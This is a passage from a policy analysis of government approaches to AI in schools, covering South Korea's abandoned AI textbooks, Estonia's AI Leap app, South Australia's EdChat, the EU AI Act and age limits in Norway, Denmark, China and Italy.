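Kelly Clancy, the New York parent who campaigned for the moratorium there, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" that did too little about pupils' well-being and learning. The ban on companion chatbots addresses one risk to well-being, but Clancy's criticism about learning is strong, because a chatbot could meet every term Keierleber describes and still write a ninth-grader's essay. Amelia Vance, a lawyer who specialises in pupil privacy, points out that companies have made many such commitments before.

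The main terms would not have solved either of Los Angeles's problems with suppliers. The right to damages is little use against a company that has run out of money, as AllHere had. The right to end a contract doesn't help much with Google, because the district wants to keep search and remove only the AI.

A district could also use this kind of contract to require a supplier to give notice before adding AI to a product, provide a switch that turns the AI off without disabling the rest, and keep that switch working until the contract ends. A small district has little power to demand this from Google. Los Angeles and New York together have more than a million pupils, and would have a better chance if they negotiated jointly and were willing to change search engines.

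## South Korea, Estonia and South Australia: governments that supplied AI to schools

New York and Los Angeles spent 2026 trying to control AI that companies had already made available to their pupils. Three other governments chose AI tools and supplied them to schools. South Korea had publishers develop AI textbooks for the whole country, Estonia adapted ChatGPT for its upper-secondary pupils, and the state of South Australia built a chatbot. Such a government decides who gets the tool and when, and it can see the log-ins, so it should find a feedback loop easier to run than a school whose pupils use their own chatbots.

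### South Korea: a launch without a pilot

In January 2023 South Korea's education ministry announced that AI digital textbooks would reach schools in 2025. The textbooks were mainly adaptive exercise software. The World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms* explains that they recorded pupils' performance in real time, adjusted the pace and difficulty for each pupil, and showed the teacher in detail how everyone was doing. A seventh-grader who kept getting equations wrong might be given easier ones, and the teacher could see who else was stuck.

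The rollout was to begin in March 2025 with grades 3, 4, 7 and 10, in maths, English, computing and Korean for special education. The original timetable, reported in Asia Economy's *Introduction of AI Digital Textbooks from 2025*, was to add grades 5, 6 and 8 in 2026 and grade 9 in 2027, with more subjects each year. By 2028 pupils would use AI textbooks in most subjects.

South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, later examined how the ministry had decided on this plan. According to Asia Economy's *Board of Audit and Inspection*, officials made the decision in seven internal meetings. They then held 22 forums, workshops and other meetings, but never asked pupils, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce the textbooks, or whether to make them compulsory. The ministry invited publishers to submit textbooks in August 2023 but supplied key technical standards only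 in December, so publishers had to redesign systems they had already begun.

The ministry approved 76 textbooks from 12 applicants at the end of November 2024, about three months before the school year began. On the same day, it dropped Korean and home economics from the plan and delayed social studies and science by a year.

The auditors found that the ministry had run no pilot before committing the country to the textbooks. A timeline in Breeze in Flow's *South Korea reverses AI textbook policy after public and legal pushback* lists one in spring 2024, but that is hard to reconcile with the audit, and the ministry had not yet approved any textbooks by then. There was a trial run early in 2025. Asia Economy's *AI Textbook Pilot Operation Date Changed Three Times* reports that it was meant to let teachers check that the software worked, and that the date kept slipping because schools were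 late in choosing textbooks and the ministry was still negotiating fees. The trial started only weeks before the launch, so it could find bugs but left no time to find out whether pupils learned more.

By then the National Assembly was trying to stop the ministry from making the textbooks compulsory. On 26 December 2024 it passed a bill that downgraded them to "educational materials", which schools don't have to use. The acting president vetoed the bill, but in January the ministry agreed to let each school decide for one year whether to use the textbooks.

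### What Korean schools did with the textbooks

Shortly before AI digital textbooks launched, 3,857 of 11,921 South Korean schools, or 32.4%, had chosen to use them, according to Asia Economy's *Low Adoption Rate of AI Digital Textbooks*. The share was 24% in Seoul and 100% in Daegu, a large city in the south-east, which suggests that local officials strongly influenced schools' decisions.

Many schools that chose the textbooks then hardly used them. Between March and May 2025, the auditors found, an average of 60% of pupils in these schools never logged in, and only 8.1% used the textbooks on more than ten days. Tenth-grade English did worst, with 72.8% never logging in. If the schools that signed up were of roughly average size, the share of all pupils in the chosen grades and subjects who used an AI textbook with any regularity was:

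$$0.324 \times 0.081 \approx 0.026$$

That is about one pupil in 38. Even an excellent textbook could not have changed national results with so few regular users.

The auditors also surveyed 513 English and maths teachers at schools with the textbooks. Of these teachers, 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped using them. The most common reason, which 53% gave, was that the AI textbook was just the paper one on a screen and offered little extra benefit. Training does not seem to have solved this, although the ministry had set aside $760 million over three years to train teachers in digital technology.

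Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea* lists glitches, factual errors, pupils unable to concentrate on screens and heavier workloads for teachers. In a Rest of World report republished by Scroll.in, campaigners said the government had ignored parents and teachers and done too little to protect children's data. Jang Ha-na, of the mothers' group Political Mamas, said the textbooks made learning less effective.

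Jang may have been right, but nobody seems to have tested the claim before the Assembly decided. The auditors measured log-ins and teachers' opinions. Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025) describes the publishers' own survey, in which more than 75% of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful. But few teachers were still active users, and most of those who had found the textbooks useless had stopped using them, so a survey of active users was bound to give favorable results.

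The closest evidence on learning comes from older digital textbooks. In *STEM 영역 디지털교과서 활용 효과에 대한 메타분석*, 김, 이 and colleagues pooled 25 Korean studies of digital textbooks in maths, science and computing, and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations over paper textbooks. The gain was smaller for older pupils. This gives some support to the ministry's optimism about digital textbooks, but it doesn't show whether the AI features added anything, and results from small studies with willing teachers often don't hold up in a national rollout.

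### The law of August 2025 and its aftermath

On 4 August 2025, five months after the launch, the National Assembly passed a second law against the textbooks, this time under a new president. According to The Star's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks, leaving schools, companies without funding* (2025), the law limited the definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books and excluded "learning support software using intelligent information technology". Schools could still use the software, but they lost the government money that paid for it. Some had already secured subscriptions for the second semester. A computer science teacher in the same report thought using the textbooks in class was now almost impossible. Asia Economy's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* cited a forecast that take-up would fall to 2–3%.

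The Assembly had asked for the audit in February, and the auditors published it on 17 December, four months after the vote. The launch was the flagship education policy of President Yoon Suk Yeol, whom South Korea removed from office in 2025 after he declared martial law. The reversal was tied more closely to the change of government than to any evidence. The log-ins suggest that the Assembly was probably right about these textbooks, but they don't show whether better ones would be worth buying.

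South Korea's textbooks were a case of unmonitored adoption because the ministry did not plan to measure learning and had committed to adding grades and subjects before the first results could have come in. The January compromise could have provided feedback. Every school in Daegu took part but only a quarter of those in Seoul did, so researchers could have compared how scores changed in the two cities, though with so little use even a year might have shown nothing.

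The reversal was quick but expensive. Hong (2026), in *AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds*, reports that the government spent 1.41 trillion won, or about $910 million, on preparations between 2023 and 2025. As with Peru's laptops, most of the money was spent before anyone knew the results. Publishers say they invested another 800 billion won. Costs would have kept growing, as the ministry expected subscription fees to rise from 336 billion won in 2025 to 1.07 trillion won in 2028. It had told provincial education offices to pay these fees without first consulting the offices.

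Publishers filed a constitutional complaint in November 2025, and in June 2026 more than ten of them sued the ministry for about 200 billion won in damages. A separate case challenged the ministry's decision to let schools choose. A Seoul court dismissed it on 23 July 2026 without ruling on the merits, according to the Korean newspaper 이데일리's *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"* (2026). One large publisher, Chunjae Textbook, began a restructuring that could eliminate hundreds of jobs, and another company, Woongjin Thinkbig, left the business. 박 (2026), in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*, found in late November that education-technology firms were still cutting hiring and new projects, while a law to support the industry had stalled.

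The publishers have a reasonable grievance. In October 2023 the ministry told them that every school would have to adopt the textbooks, so they hired staff and developed products on that basis. A pilot with a few hundred schools would have given them a smaller market at first, but it would also have given them early warning of problems.

The auditors asked the ministry to test new kinds of textbook in pilots before introducing them. The ministry's next project is more modest. Its press release *인공지능(AI) 교과, 교원이 주도하여 교육자료부터 인정교과서까지 만든다* (2026) says that this time teachers will write the textbooks, for 16 courses that teach pupils about AI. Schools will use them from March 2028.

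### Estonia: teachers first

Estonia's president, Alar Karis, announced the AI Leap programme early in 2025. Eurydice, the European Union's information network on education, credits the idea to the president's digital advisers, the education ministry and technology entrepreneurs, including founders of Skype and the payments company Wise. The state and private donors run it together. Shah (2026) recounts in *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* that officials knew pupils were already using chatbots for homework and thought a ban impractical, so they decided to change how teachers teach.

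The first phase of Estonia's AI Leap programme covers 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and their 4,700 teachers, according to the programme's *For whom and when*. AI Leap opened talks with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies, and planned to test ChatGPT and Gemini over the summer. Support for teachers began in August 2025, before the school year, and included training, a website for sharing material, and a group in each school for teachers to learn from one another. *AI Leap Estonia*, from the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, describes training in how AI works, how to adapt lessons to individual pupils, and how to use the digital learning tools Estonian schools already had.

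Pupils had to wait longer, because Estonia did not simply give them ChatGPT accounts in September. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* describes how the ministry, university researchers and OpenAI adapted ChatGPT Edu, the company's version for education, into an app for Estonian schools. The app answers pupils with questions instead of finished solutions. If a ninth-grader asks for a paragraph on the causes of a war, it is supposed to ask which cause the pupil thinks mattered most, and why.

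About 900 pupils tried the app between October and December 2025, and it opened to everyone in the programme in late January 2026. Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, compared the work to "building a plane while it's flying".

The app's design responds to the fear that pupils will come to depend on chatbots. "If they rely entirely on ChatGPT then no learning actually happens," Saadjärv, speaking for the programme, told The Innovator in *Focus On AI*. Estonia was confident that pupils who had learned to direct their own studies would avoid such dependence. That is plausible for the keenest pupils, but a trial ought to test it. A pupil who finds the app's questions tiresome can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab.

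### The first year of AI Leap

The first-year figures mostly measure use. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study for public servants, reports that 7,700 pupils had activated accounts by March 2026 and that just under half of them used the app each week. So 39% of the 20,000 pupils in the programme had activated an account, and fewer than one in five used the app weekly. Pupils in the earlier test liked the questions and were glad that OpenAI did not train its models on their conversations. Some worried about AI's environmental impact.

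Laura Kalda, the programme's chief operations officer, told a committee of the Irish parliament that 99% of upper-secondary schools had joined voluntarily (Irish Examiner, *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*). This is an impressive achievement for the organisers, but it leaves researchers with almost no schools for comparison.

Whether the app improves learning was still unknown in the spring, with findings due later in 2026. The researchers have set themselves a hard task. Kairit Tammets, who leads a project on pupils' thinking skills, says in Research in Estonia's *To change how students think, start with the teachers* (2025) that the aim is to move "from factual knowledge towards more reasoned thinking". Exams measure facts and procedures more easily than reasoning. National averages will not help much either. If the weekly users gained 0.1 standard deviations,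 and they make up 19% of the pupils, the average would rise by:

$$0.1 \times 0.19 = 0.019$$

A change that small would be undetectable among the other differences between one year group and the next. Comparing users with non-users could overstate the effect, since pupils who choose to use a demanding app every week are probably keener to begin with.

Estonia could have dealt with both problems when it released the app. If it had drawn lots in January 2026 and given the app to half the schools at once and the rest in September, researchers could have compared two randomly chosen groups for a term and a half. Pupils in the schools still waiting would have kept using ordinary chatbots, which are what the government most needs to compare the app with. The programme's teachers could have trained in the meantime.

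AI Leap is already growing. Its two-year target is 48,000 pupils and 6,700 teachers (Euronews, 2026), and in November 2026 Eurydice announced its expansion across general and vocational schools. The government had been planning to add vocational schools since February 2025, so that step can hardly have depended on the first year's results. Estonia is more careful with younger children. Kalda said the programme was waiting for an impact study before approaching primary schools, because it did not expect those pupils to have the necessary critical thinking skills yet.

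For upper-secondary pupils, AI Leap has most of a feedback loop. It has researchers, pupils' reactions have already reached the app's developers, and the government could close the accounts without rewriting the curriculum. But the government does not seem to have decided what results would lead it to end the programme. For younger pupils, Estonia is regulating first while it waits for a study, which gives it a reason to measure the effects on older pupils properly.

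### South Australia: a state chatbot

In 2023 most Australian states blocked ChatGPT in government schools, but South Australia did not. Martin Westwell, the chief executive of its education department, said in Education Today's *AI in SA's Schools* (2023) that the only question was how to learn to use such tools safely and ethically.

The South Australian Department for Education worked with Microsoft to build EdChat, which runs on the same kind of model as ChatGPT. The department's account of the tool, *EdChat*, says that the department keeps the data in Australia and sends none of it to ChatGPT's servers. A filter blocks inappropriate material and can alert the school if a pupil types something worrying, though nobody watches the conversations live. Eight high schools used EdChat for eight weeks in the first phase, and eight more joined later.

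Westwell's column *AI in education* is one of the clearest statements of the feedback-loop approach by someone who runs a school system. Westwell uses the term "feedback loops" and argues that waiting for research to settle on good practice would leave schools "constantly playing catch-up". The department therefore set safety limits, gave pupils and teachers freedom within them, and watched the results, "ready to amplify the positive and dampen the negative".

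The department mainly tracked use. The data firm Quantium Telstra analysed a year of records, starting in July 2023, for 9,766 pupils and 1,414 educators at the 16 schools. The results looked encouraging. *AI tool to roll out to all public high schools* (2025), the department's announcement, says that 41% of pupils had used EdChat at least once, and the review found that 94% of pupils' interactions related to school subjects. Town and country pupils took up EdChat at nearly the same rate.

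The 94% figure is less reliable than it looks. According to the appendix to the review, *EdChat* (2024), the analysts had a language model summarise each of about 90,000 interactions and assign it to a subject using keywords. English came first with 23%, and science second with 20%. But "cooking" counted as food and hospitality, "fitness" and "sports" as health and physical education, and "comedy" as drama. A pupil's request for a joke or a workout could therefore count as curriculum-related. The analysts called the figures indicative only.

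More importantly, the measure would count a pupil's request for EdChat to write a whole essay on *Macbeth* as an interaction about English. It is useful for separating schoolwork from play, but teachers were worried about how pupils do their schoolwork.

One small study came closer to that. Researchers graded the complexity of the questions that 14 pupils had asked EdChat about the Opium Wars, using a scale that teachers normally apply to pupils' answers. Just over a third of the interactions were complex, and every pupil asked at least one complex question. Westwell takes this as evidence against the idea that AI makes pupils passive. But one of the examples in the column asks what the treaty after the wars reveals about the effects of British imperialism, which sounds a lot like a question a history teacher would set. If a pupil pasted in a question from an assignment, the grade would reflect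 the teacher's thinking rather than the pupil's.

University researchers Kovanovic, de Laat and Marrone evaluated the trial separately, surveying about 90 teachers and 700 pupils. *What do schools and teachers think of AI in classrooms?* reports the teachers' views, which were published first. Teachers felt safer with EdChat than with ChatGPT and saved time on lesson plans. They also reported that it gave wrong answers, which pupils might accept without checking, and that plagiarism was harder to spot. A history teacher found that the safety filter got in the way of lessons. A trial can reveal such a fault quickly, and the department can fix it because it owns the software.

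### The expansion of EdChat

The department opened EdChat to all its staff in late 2024 and began offering it to every public secondary school in the last term of 2025. Each school decides with its community whether and when to join. The department published the review of the trial on 15 September 2025, the day it announced the expansion. The analysts had finished their work the previous November, so officials had ten months to learn from the findings before the public saw them.

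South Australia collected feedback on EdChat's safety and uptake and used it to guide the rollout. It started with 16 schools, hired outsiders to review the records, and expanded in stages that schools can decline. However, neither the review nor the teacher survey tested what pupils could do without EdChat, so the state adopted it without monitoring its effect on learning. The first schools were also early adopters, so their experience may be better than other schools can expect.

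The department could easily have arranged a test. The appendix shows that some schools gave EdChat to certain year groups in July 2023 and to others only months later. One school gave it to its oldest pupils eleven months before the year below. If the department had staggered access at random, and all the pupils had written a supervised essay before and after, it could have had an answer before the trial ended.

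Other states soon moved in South Australia's direction, and New South Wales started a trial of its own tool in early 2024. Australia also has a national framework for generative AI in schools, which the federal government published in November 2023. It says that AI has "great potential" to help teachers and pupils and sets out principles for using it safely. Education ministers committed to reviewing the framework every year, which suits a fast-moving technology better than a fixed rule would. But the experience of the American regulators in McCray and colleagues' study showed that planned reviews are only useful if somebody is producing new evidence for them. Most of the Australian evidence so far is about who used the tools and whether they liked them.

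### Speed, log-ins and the power to stop

Placed side by side, the three programmes differ less in speed and popularity than their reputations suggest.

| | South Korea | Estonia | South Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to general release | 26 months from announcement | 11 months from announcement | 27 months from first use in schools |
| Classroom trial beforehand | None | About 900 pupils for up to three months | 16 schools for about a year |
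| Pupils with access who had used it | 40% within three months | 39% within about two months | 41% within a year |
| Effect on learning known before the wider release | No | No | No |
| What it takes to stop | A law, and perhaps compensation | Closing the app's accounts | A decision by the school or department |

South Korea took 26 months, almost as long as South Australia, so haste alone does not explain the failure. The South Korean ministry had time for a year-long pilot but spent the period approving textbooks and arguing over whether schools would have to use them.

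The third row is more surprising, because in all three places about six pupils in ten had not used the tool at all. South Korea's auditors treated that as a sign of failure, while South Australia's department reported "strong uptake". The comparison is a little unfair to EdChat, because pupils expect to open a textbook in every lesson but a chatbot only when they need one. It is also unfair to Estonia, whose pupils had had the app for only a couple of months. Even so, the auditors and the department drew opposite conclusions from about the same figure, because nobody had said beforehand what figure would count as success.

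Each government's ability to stop depended mostly on how much it had promised others. South Australia had promised very little, since schools could keep teaching as before and the department owned the tool. Estonia relies on an American company's model, which carries the risks that Los Angeles has run into, but its schools have not replaced their textbooks. South Korea promised a whole industry a national market, and publishers are now suing the education ministry for losses they say the change of policy caused.

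### Miami-Dade and the federal push

American authorities also supplied AI to schools. Miami-Dade County in Florida, the third-largest US school district, trained more than 1,000 educators and in 2025 began giving Google's Gemini to over 105,000 high-school pupils, according to WLRN's *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future* (2025). In February 2026 the district extended the partnership to SAT practice exams. Its accounts of the programme describe access and training but no test of what pupils learn without Gemini, so the programme looks like unmonitored adoption.

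President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, set up a White House task force and encouraged partnerships with companies to produce teaching material on AI. It gave federal backing to districts that wanted to move quickly but did not require them to measure the results.

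## The EU, Norway and China: limits set by law or by age

South Korea, Estonia and South Australia gave pupils AI before anyone knew whether it helped them learn. The European Union, Norway and China began with limits. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law covering the whole economy, sets rules by an AI system's purpose, while Norway and China set theirs by the pupil's age.

### The ban on reading pupils' emotions

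The AI Act forbids AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces. A company may not sell a system for that purpose, and a school may not use one. The European Commission, which drafts and helps enforce EU law, reads the ban as covering systems that work from biometric data, such as faces and voices. A school therefore can't use cameras and software to detect which students are bored.

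The law exempts systems meant for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidance also allows emotion recognition in role-play exercises, such as actor training, if the results can't affect anyone's marks. Software that tracks where a candidate looks during an online exam falls outside the ban because it doesn't infer emotions. A chatbot that detects from typed messages that a pupil is unhappy is also outside the ban, because the content of a message isn't biometric data.

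Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the ban. The software is unreliable because people show emotions differently across cultures and situations, and pupils are in a weak position to refuse it. The second reason would remain even if the software improved.

### High-risk uses in education

The Act allows other uses but classes some as high-risk, which brings heavy duties. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the list, which has four entries for education.

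| High-risk use | Example |
|---|---|
| Deciding who is admitted, or which school a pupil attends | Software ranks applicants to an upper-secondary school |
| Evaluating what pupils have learned, including to steer their later learning | Software marks essays, or picks the next exercise from a pupil's last answers |
| Assessing the level of education a pupil should get | Software recommends an academic or a vocational course |
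| Watching for forbidden behaviour during tests | Software flags a candidate who keeps looking away from the screen |

The lawmakers' concern was that such systems can shape the course of a person's education and career, and can repeat old patterns of discrimination.

A system on the list is exempt from the duties if it does only a minor job, such as sorting application forms, and does not profile anyone. Suppliers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must document the decision and, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, still register the system in an EU database. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, so few programs that assess pupils could use the exemption.

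### What suppliers and schools must do

Before selling essay-marking software to an English department in an EU country, a supplier must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and consider in particular whether the software could harm people under 18. The supplier must also check the training data for bias, test the software's accuracy, write instructions, and design the software so that it keeps records and a person can overrule it.

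In education, the supplier then certifies its own compliance. The law doesn't require an outside body to examine the software, so a marking program could reach schools without an independent test.

Before using the program, a public school must also assess how it might affect people's fundamental rights, send the result to the national authority and register its use. The school must assign a trained person to oversee the program, and must tell pupils that AI plays a part in decisions about them.

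Once the program is in use, the school must follow the instructions, monitor how the program performs and keep its records for at least six months. If teachers have reason to think it presents a risk, perhaps because it marks down pupils who write in a second language, the school must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authority. A pupil can also ask the school to explain a decision that significantly affects them.

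None of this requires anyone to show that pupils write better in schools that use the software.

### The postponement to December 2027

The emotion ban has applied since 2 February 2025, when the Act's original prohibitions took effect (Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months for education and several other fields. This amending law took effect six days before the duties were due to begin (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)).

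| Date | What applies to schools |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the high-risk duties, now postponed |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on how suppliers should monitor their systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for education |

The Act came into force in August 2024. A pupil who started ninth grade that autumn will be in twelfth grade when the duties begin.

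Even then, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, systems already on the market will have a grace period. Under the 2024 text, these generally had to comply only after a significant design change, although systems for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 in any case. A district that buys marking software in 2026 may therefore use it for years before the duties apply, but data-protection law already restricts important decisions that software makes alone.

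Suppliers also lack final guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, more than three months after the original due date. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission took comments until 23 June and had no formal timetable for adopting the text. The guidelines will not be binding once adopted.

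The software is already on sale, but the safeguards are still a year away. A regulate-first law is supposed to have its safeguards ready before the technology spreads.

### Chatbots and homework

The EU AI Act's high-risk list covers AI used to assess pupils. It does not cover a chatbot that writes a ninth-grader's essay at home, because the chatbot is not used for assessment and its supplier sells it as a general assistant. The pupil has no duties under the Act either, because it excludes people who use AI for personal purposes.

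The Act does put some duties on the companies behind chatbots. For example, they must make clear to users that the chatbot is an AI, and the makers of the underlying models must document those models. But these rules have little to do with whether pupils learn.

Timing is part of the explanation. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, with education already on the high-risk list, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. EU treaties also leave the content of teaching to member states, so a European rule on homework would have been hard to justify. There is also a good case for starting with software that judges people, because pupils can't opt out of a program that decides on a university place the way they can stop using a chatbot.

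The boundary still produces some odd results. South Korea's AI textbooks, which adjusted exercises to each pupil's performance, would probably count as high-risk. Estonia's app, which replies to pupils with questions, probably would not if it doesn't assess them, though worries about dependence apply to it at least as much.

An ordinary chatbot can also become high-risk depending on how a teacher uses it. Under the Act, whoever puts a general tool to a high-risk use may take on the duties of a supplier. From December 2027, a school whose teachers paste essays into a chatbot and use the marks it gives could be responsible for documentation and testing that lawmakers designed for software companies.

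AI detectors are another unclear case, because the list refers to forbidden behaviour "during tests", which fits a camera in an online exam better than software that checks coursework afterwards.

### Monitoring inside a regulate-first law

The Act also creates a kind of feedback loop. Steptoe confirms that suppliers of high-risk systems must still have a plan for monitoring them after sale, although the amendment replaced a compulsory template with guidance. The supplier of a marking program, for example, collects information on how it performs in schools, and schools report problems. If a serious incident occurs, the supplier must normally tell the national authority within 15 days, and the authority can order the supplier to fix the program or take it off the market.

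So someone collects information, someone has to read it, and an authority can reverse the decision to allow the product. The weakness is that they have to look for serious incidents, a term that covers only death or serious harm to health, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to infrastructure, property or the environment. It would include an admissions program that unfairly rejected girls, but not a marking program that rewarded long words and so led pupils to stop planning their essays.

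The supplier also does much of the monitoring, and has little commercial reason to look for harm that the law doesn't name.

### Norway's advice of June 2026

National governments have dealt with pupils' own use more directly. On 19 June 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced limits for schools, which Norway, as a non-member of the EU, set independently. Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen* gives the government's instructions to its education directorate:

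- Pupils in grades 1 to 7 should, with few exceptions, have no access to AI.
- Pupils in grades 8 to 10 may use it gradually and cautiously, but only once their teachers know enough about it.
- Pupils in upper-secondary school should learn to use it appropriately, to prepare for further study and work.

Ammon News' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, lists three age groups: 6 to 13, 14 to 16 and 17 to 19. It says that pupils aged 14 to 16 should use AI under teachers' supervision and that the new standards would take effect when the school year starts in late August.

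The government asked for national recommendations, not a law, though many headlines called this a ban. In 2024 the directorate (Utdanningsdirektoratet) had already suggested shielding the youngest pupils from AI. Its earlier advice, *Alderstilpasset bruk av KI*, let school owners, which are mostly municipalities, judge whether it made sense to offer these pupils AI, while the new advice is not to offer it by default.

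A curriculum change that summer has more legal weight. *Læreplanendring om varsom bruk av digitale enheter på 1.-4. trinn* (2026), an email from Utdanningsdirektoratet to schools and municipalities, announced that from 1 August every curriculum would require special caution with digital devices in grades 1 to 4. The government also plans a law to guarantee pupils printed teaching materials, according to Sørbø and Elster's *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen* (2026), a report for the broadcaster NRK.

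### Norway's reasons and evidence

Støre argued that uncritical use of AI makes children more likely to skip important steps in learning. The education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, said pupils should learn to read, write and calculate before they use AI. She argued that the youngest lack the knowledge, critical reflection and self-control to use it well. She also said Norway must not repeat the mistake of uncritically giving young children digital devices in school.

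The government cited falling basic skills in PISA and in PIRLS, an international reading test for younger children. One Norwegian pupil in four reads below the level the OECD considers necessary for further education and work. A report by the national auditor the same month found that almost a third of pupils finish lower-secondary school with inadequate reading and maths, according to Digi.no's *Regjeringen innrømmer negativ trend for skolen*.

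These figures show a serious problem, but chatbots can't have caused the decline in the international tests. The latest results available in June 2026 came from PIRLS in 2021 and PISA in the spring of 2022, both held before ChatGPT was released. The figures do support the argument that a school system whose students are weak in the basics should be slow to add another risk to those skills.

Norway knew less about AI itself. In a 2025 survey, 65% of primary heads and 89% of lower-secondary heads said that their pupils used it, but these figures don't show how often or for what. *Kunstig intelligens i skolen* (Marti, Rønning and Johansen, 2026), an interview study of head teachers for the directorate, describes knowledge of how schools use AI in practice as limited. The Next Web's *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn* adds that it was unclear whether pupils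 used AI enough to cause measurable harm.

The government therefore acted without waiting for proof, as the Rio wording of the precautionary principle allows.

### Exceptions and reactions

Pupils who need AI-based tools will keep them. Nordtun accepted that good AI can help in some situations, such as language teaching and individually adapted lessons, and asked the directorate to look into these. Pupils should still learn about AI, even in the grades where they don't use it.

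Teachers' organisations had been asking for national action but disagreed about how far it should go. In January Helle Christin Nyhuus, who leads Norsk Lektorlag, a union for teachers with advanced degrees, complained that the authorities had let things go "far too far" without acting. The larger Utdanningsforbundet welcomed clearer guidelines in June, but its leader thought taking AI away from every primary pupil seemed very intrusive and wanted more discussion of when children should start learning about it.

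Ola Svenneby, an opposition member of parliament for the Conservatives, called the announcement "surprisingly passive" because parliament had voted unanimously in May for clear guidelines adapted to pupils' ages. That vote came from a proposal to prevent cheating. Stortinget's *Innst. 268 S (2025–2026)* shows that Svenneby and two colleagues had also asked for changes to exams and a secure browser in every school for written assessments throughout the year. Those measures would do more than an age limit to show teachers what a 15-year-old can write unaided.

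Researchers have put more stress on understanding AI. Forskning.no's *Forskere har undersøkt hvordan KI brukes i norske klasserom* (2026) describes University of Oslo research on how classes use it. The researchers think it's important for both teachers and pupils to understand the technology's major weaknesses. Their view supports Nordtun's plan to teach pupils about AI, and her condition that teachers learn first, but it doesn't settle whether a ten-year-old should use a chatbot in class.

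### Denmark, China and Italy

Denmark issued similar guidelines on 25 November 2026. B.T.'s *Minister* (2026) reports that schools should normally teach without generative AI, and that pupils should use it only from grade 7, and only where it helps them learn the subject. They should begin learning about it earlier, in grades 4 to 6. The government stressed that the guidelines were not a ban.

A year earlier, Eurydice reported that Danish schools had recommendations, such as discussing with pupils when and how to use AI in each subject, but no detailed national guidelines.

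Unlike Norway, Denmark published its advice together with figures on how pupils use AI. In grades 6 and 8, 44% of the pupils surveyed used it for schoolwork in class or at home. Of those, 70% used it to have something explained, 68% to get ideas, and 23% to get an answer without solving the task themselves. That last group is about one in ten of all the pupils surveyed. The ministry could repeat the survey in 2027 to see whether its advice changed how pupils use AI.

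China set its limit earlier. In May 2025 its education ministry published guidelines that bar primary pupils, who are mostly aged 6 to 12, from using open-ended generative AI on their own. Open-ended tools, such as ChatGPT, produce whatever the pupil asks for. Teachers may use them in class to support a lesson. Junior secondary pupils may explore AI output in moderation and analyse its logic, and senior secondary pupils may use AI for inquiry projects. Pupils may not copy AI answers into homework or exams at any age.

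A second set of guidelines, published at the same time, calls for lessons about AI at every stage. Young children try out technologies such as speech recognition, and older ones learn how the systems work and eventually build some. Since autumn 2025, Beijing's schools have had to provide at least eight hours of these lessons a year. China thus has six-year-olds learn about AI but lets them use the most capable tools only when a teacher is present.

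In Italy, Law 132/2025 requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 may use AI.

### What justifies an age line

These rules set quite different limits for children of the same age. The table shows what a 13-year-old could do with generative AI at school in autumn 2026, with New York City's limits by grade for comparison. Denmark's row is based on its new guidelines.

| Place | Rule for a 13-year-old |
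|---|---|
| China | May explore AI output within limits |
| Denmark | May use it where it helps with the subject |
| Norway | May use it cautiously, once teachers have the skills |
| Italy | May use it if a parent consents |
| New York City | May not use it, apart from exceptions such as disability and learning English |

Pupils in Norway and Denmark reach the grade limit in the year they turn 13. The grade numbers differ by one because Danish schooling begins with a grade 0.

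Most of the age limits fall where one stage of school ends and another begins. This makes them easy to apply, since pupils often change teachers or buildings then, but it isn't evidence that children become ready for AI at that age. Italy set its limit at 14, the age at which its data-protection law already let children consent to online services.

Nordtun's argument about basic skills gives a better reason for a limit, and the harm that the calculator studies found in grade 4 gives it some support. But by that argument, the limit should depend on skill rather than age, since a 16-year-old who has just started German is also a beginner. And if a quarter of Norwegian pupils still read badly at 15, many of them will be allowed to use AI at school before they have the basic skills Nordtun wanted them to learn first.

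A rule based on skill would require schools to test every pupil for readiness, and those who failed would watch their classmates use a tool that might have helped them. An age limit is crude, but teachers and parents can understand it, and it doesn't single out any pupil.

The evidence so far also shows more harm among older pupils. In the ALEKS maths records, practice time on word problems fell most in high school and did not detectably fall in grade 5, and the Chinese pupils whose exam scores dropped were in secondary school. The strictest limits therefore apply at the ages with the least measured harm. That doesn't show that chatbots are safe for young children, who may simply not have used them much.

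The strongest argument for limits on young children is that they probably lose little by waiting. A seven-year-old has plenty to learn without a chatbot, and missing the chatbots of 2026 won't make those of 2032 harder to use. Norway and New York make exceptions for children who would lose more by waiting, such as those who need help to communicate. The argument weakens steadily with age, because a 15-year-old is closer to work and university and already uses AI at home.

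### Review dates and tests for lifting the limits

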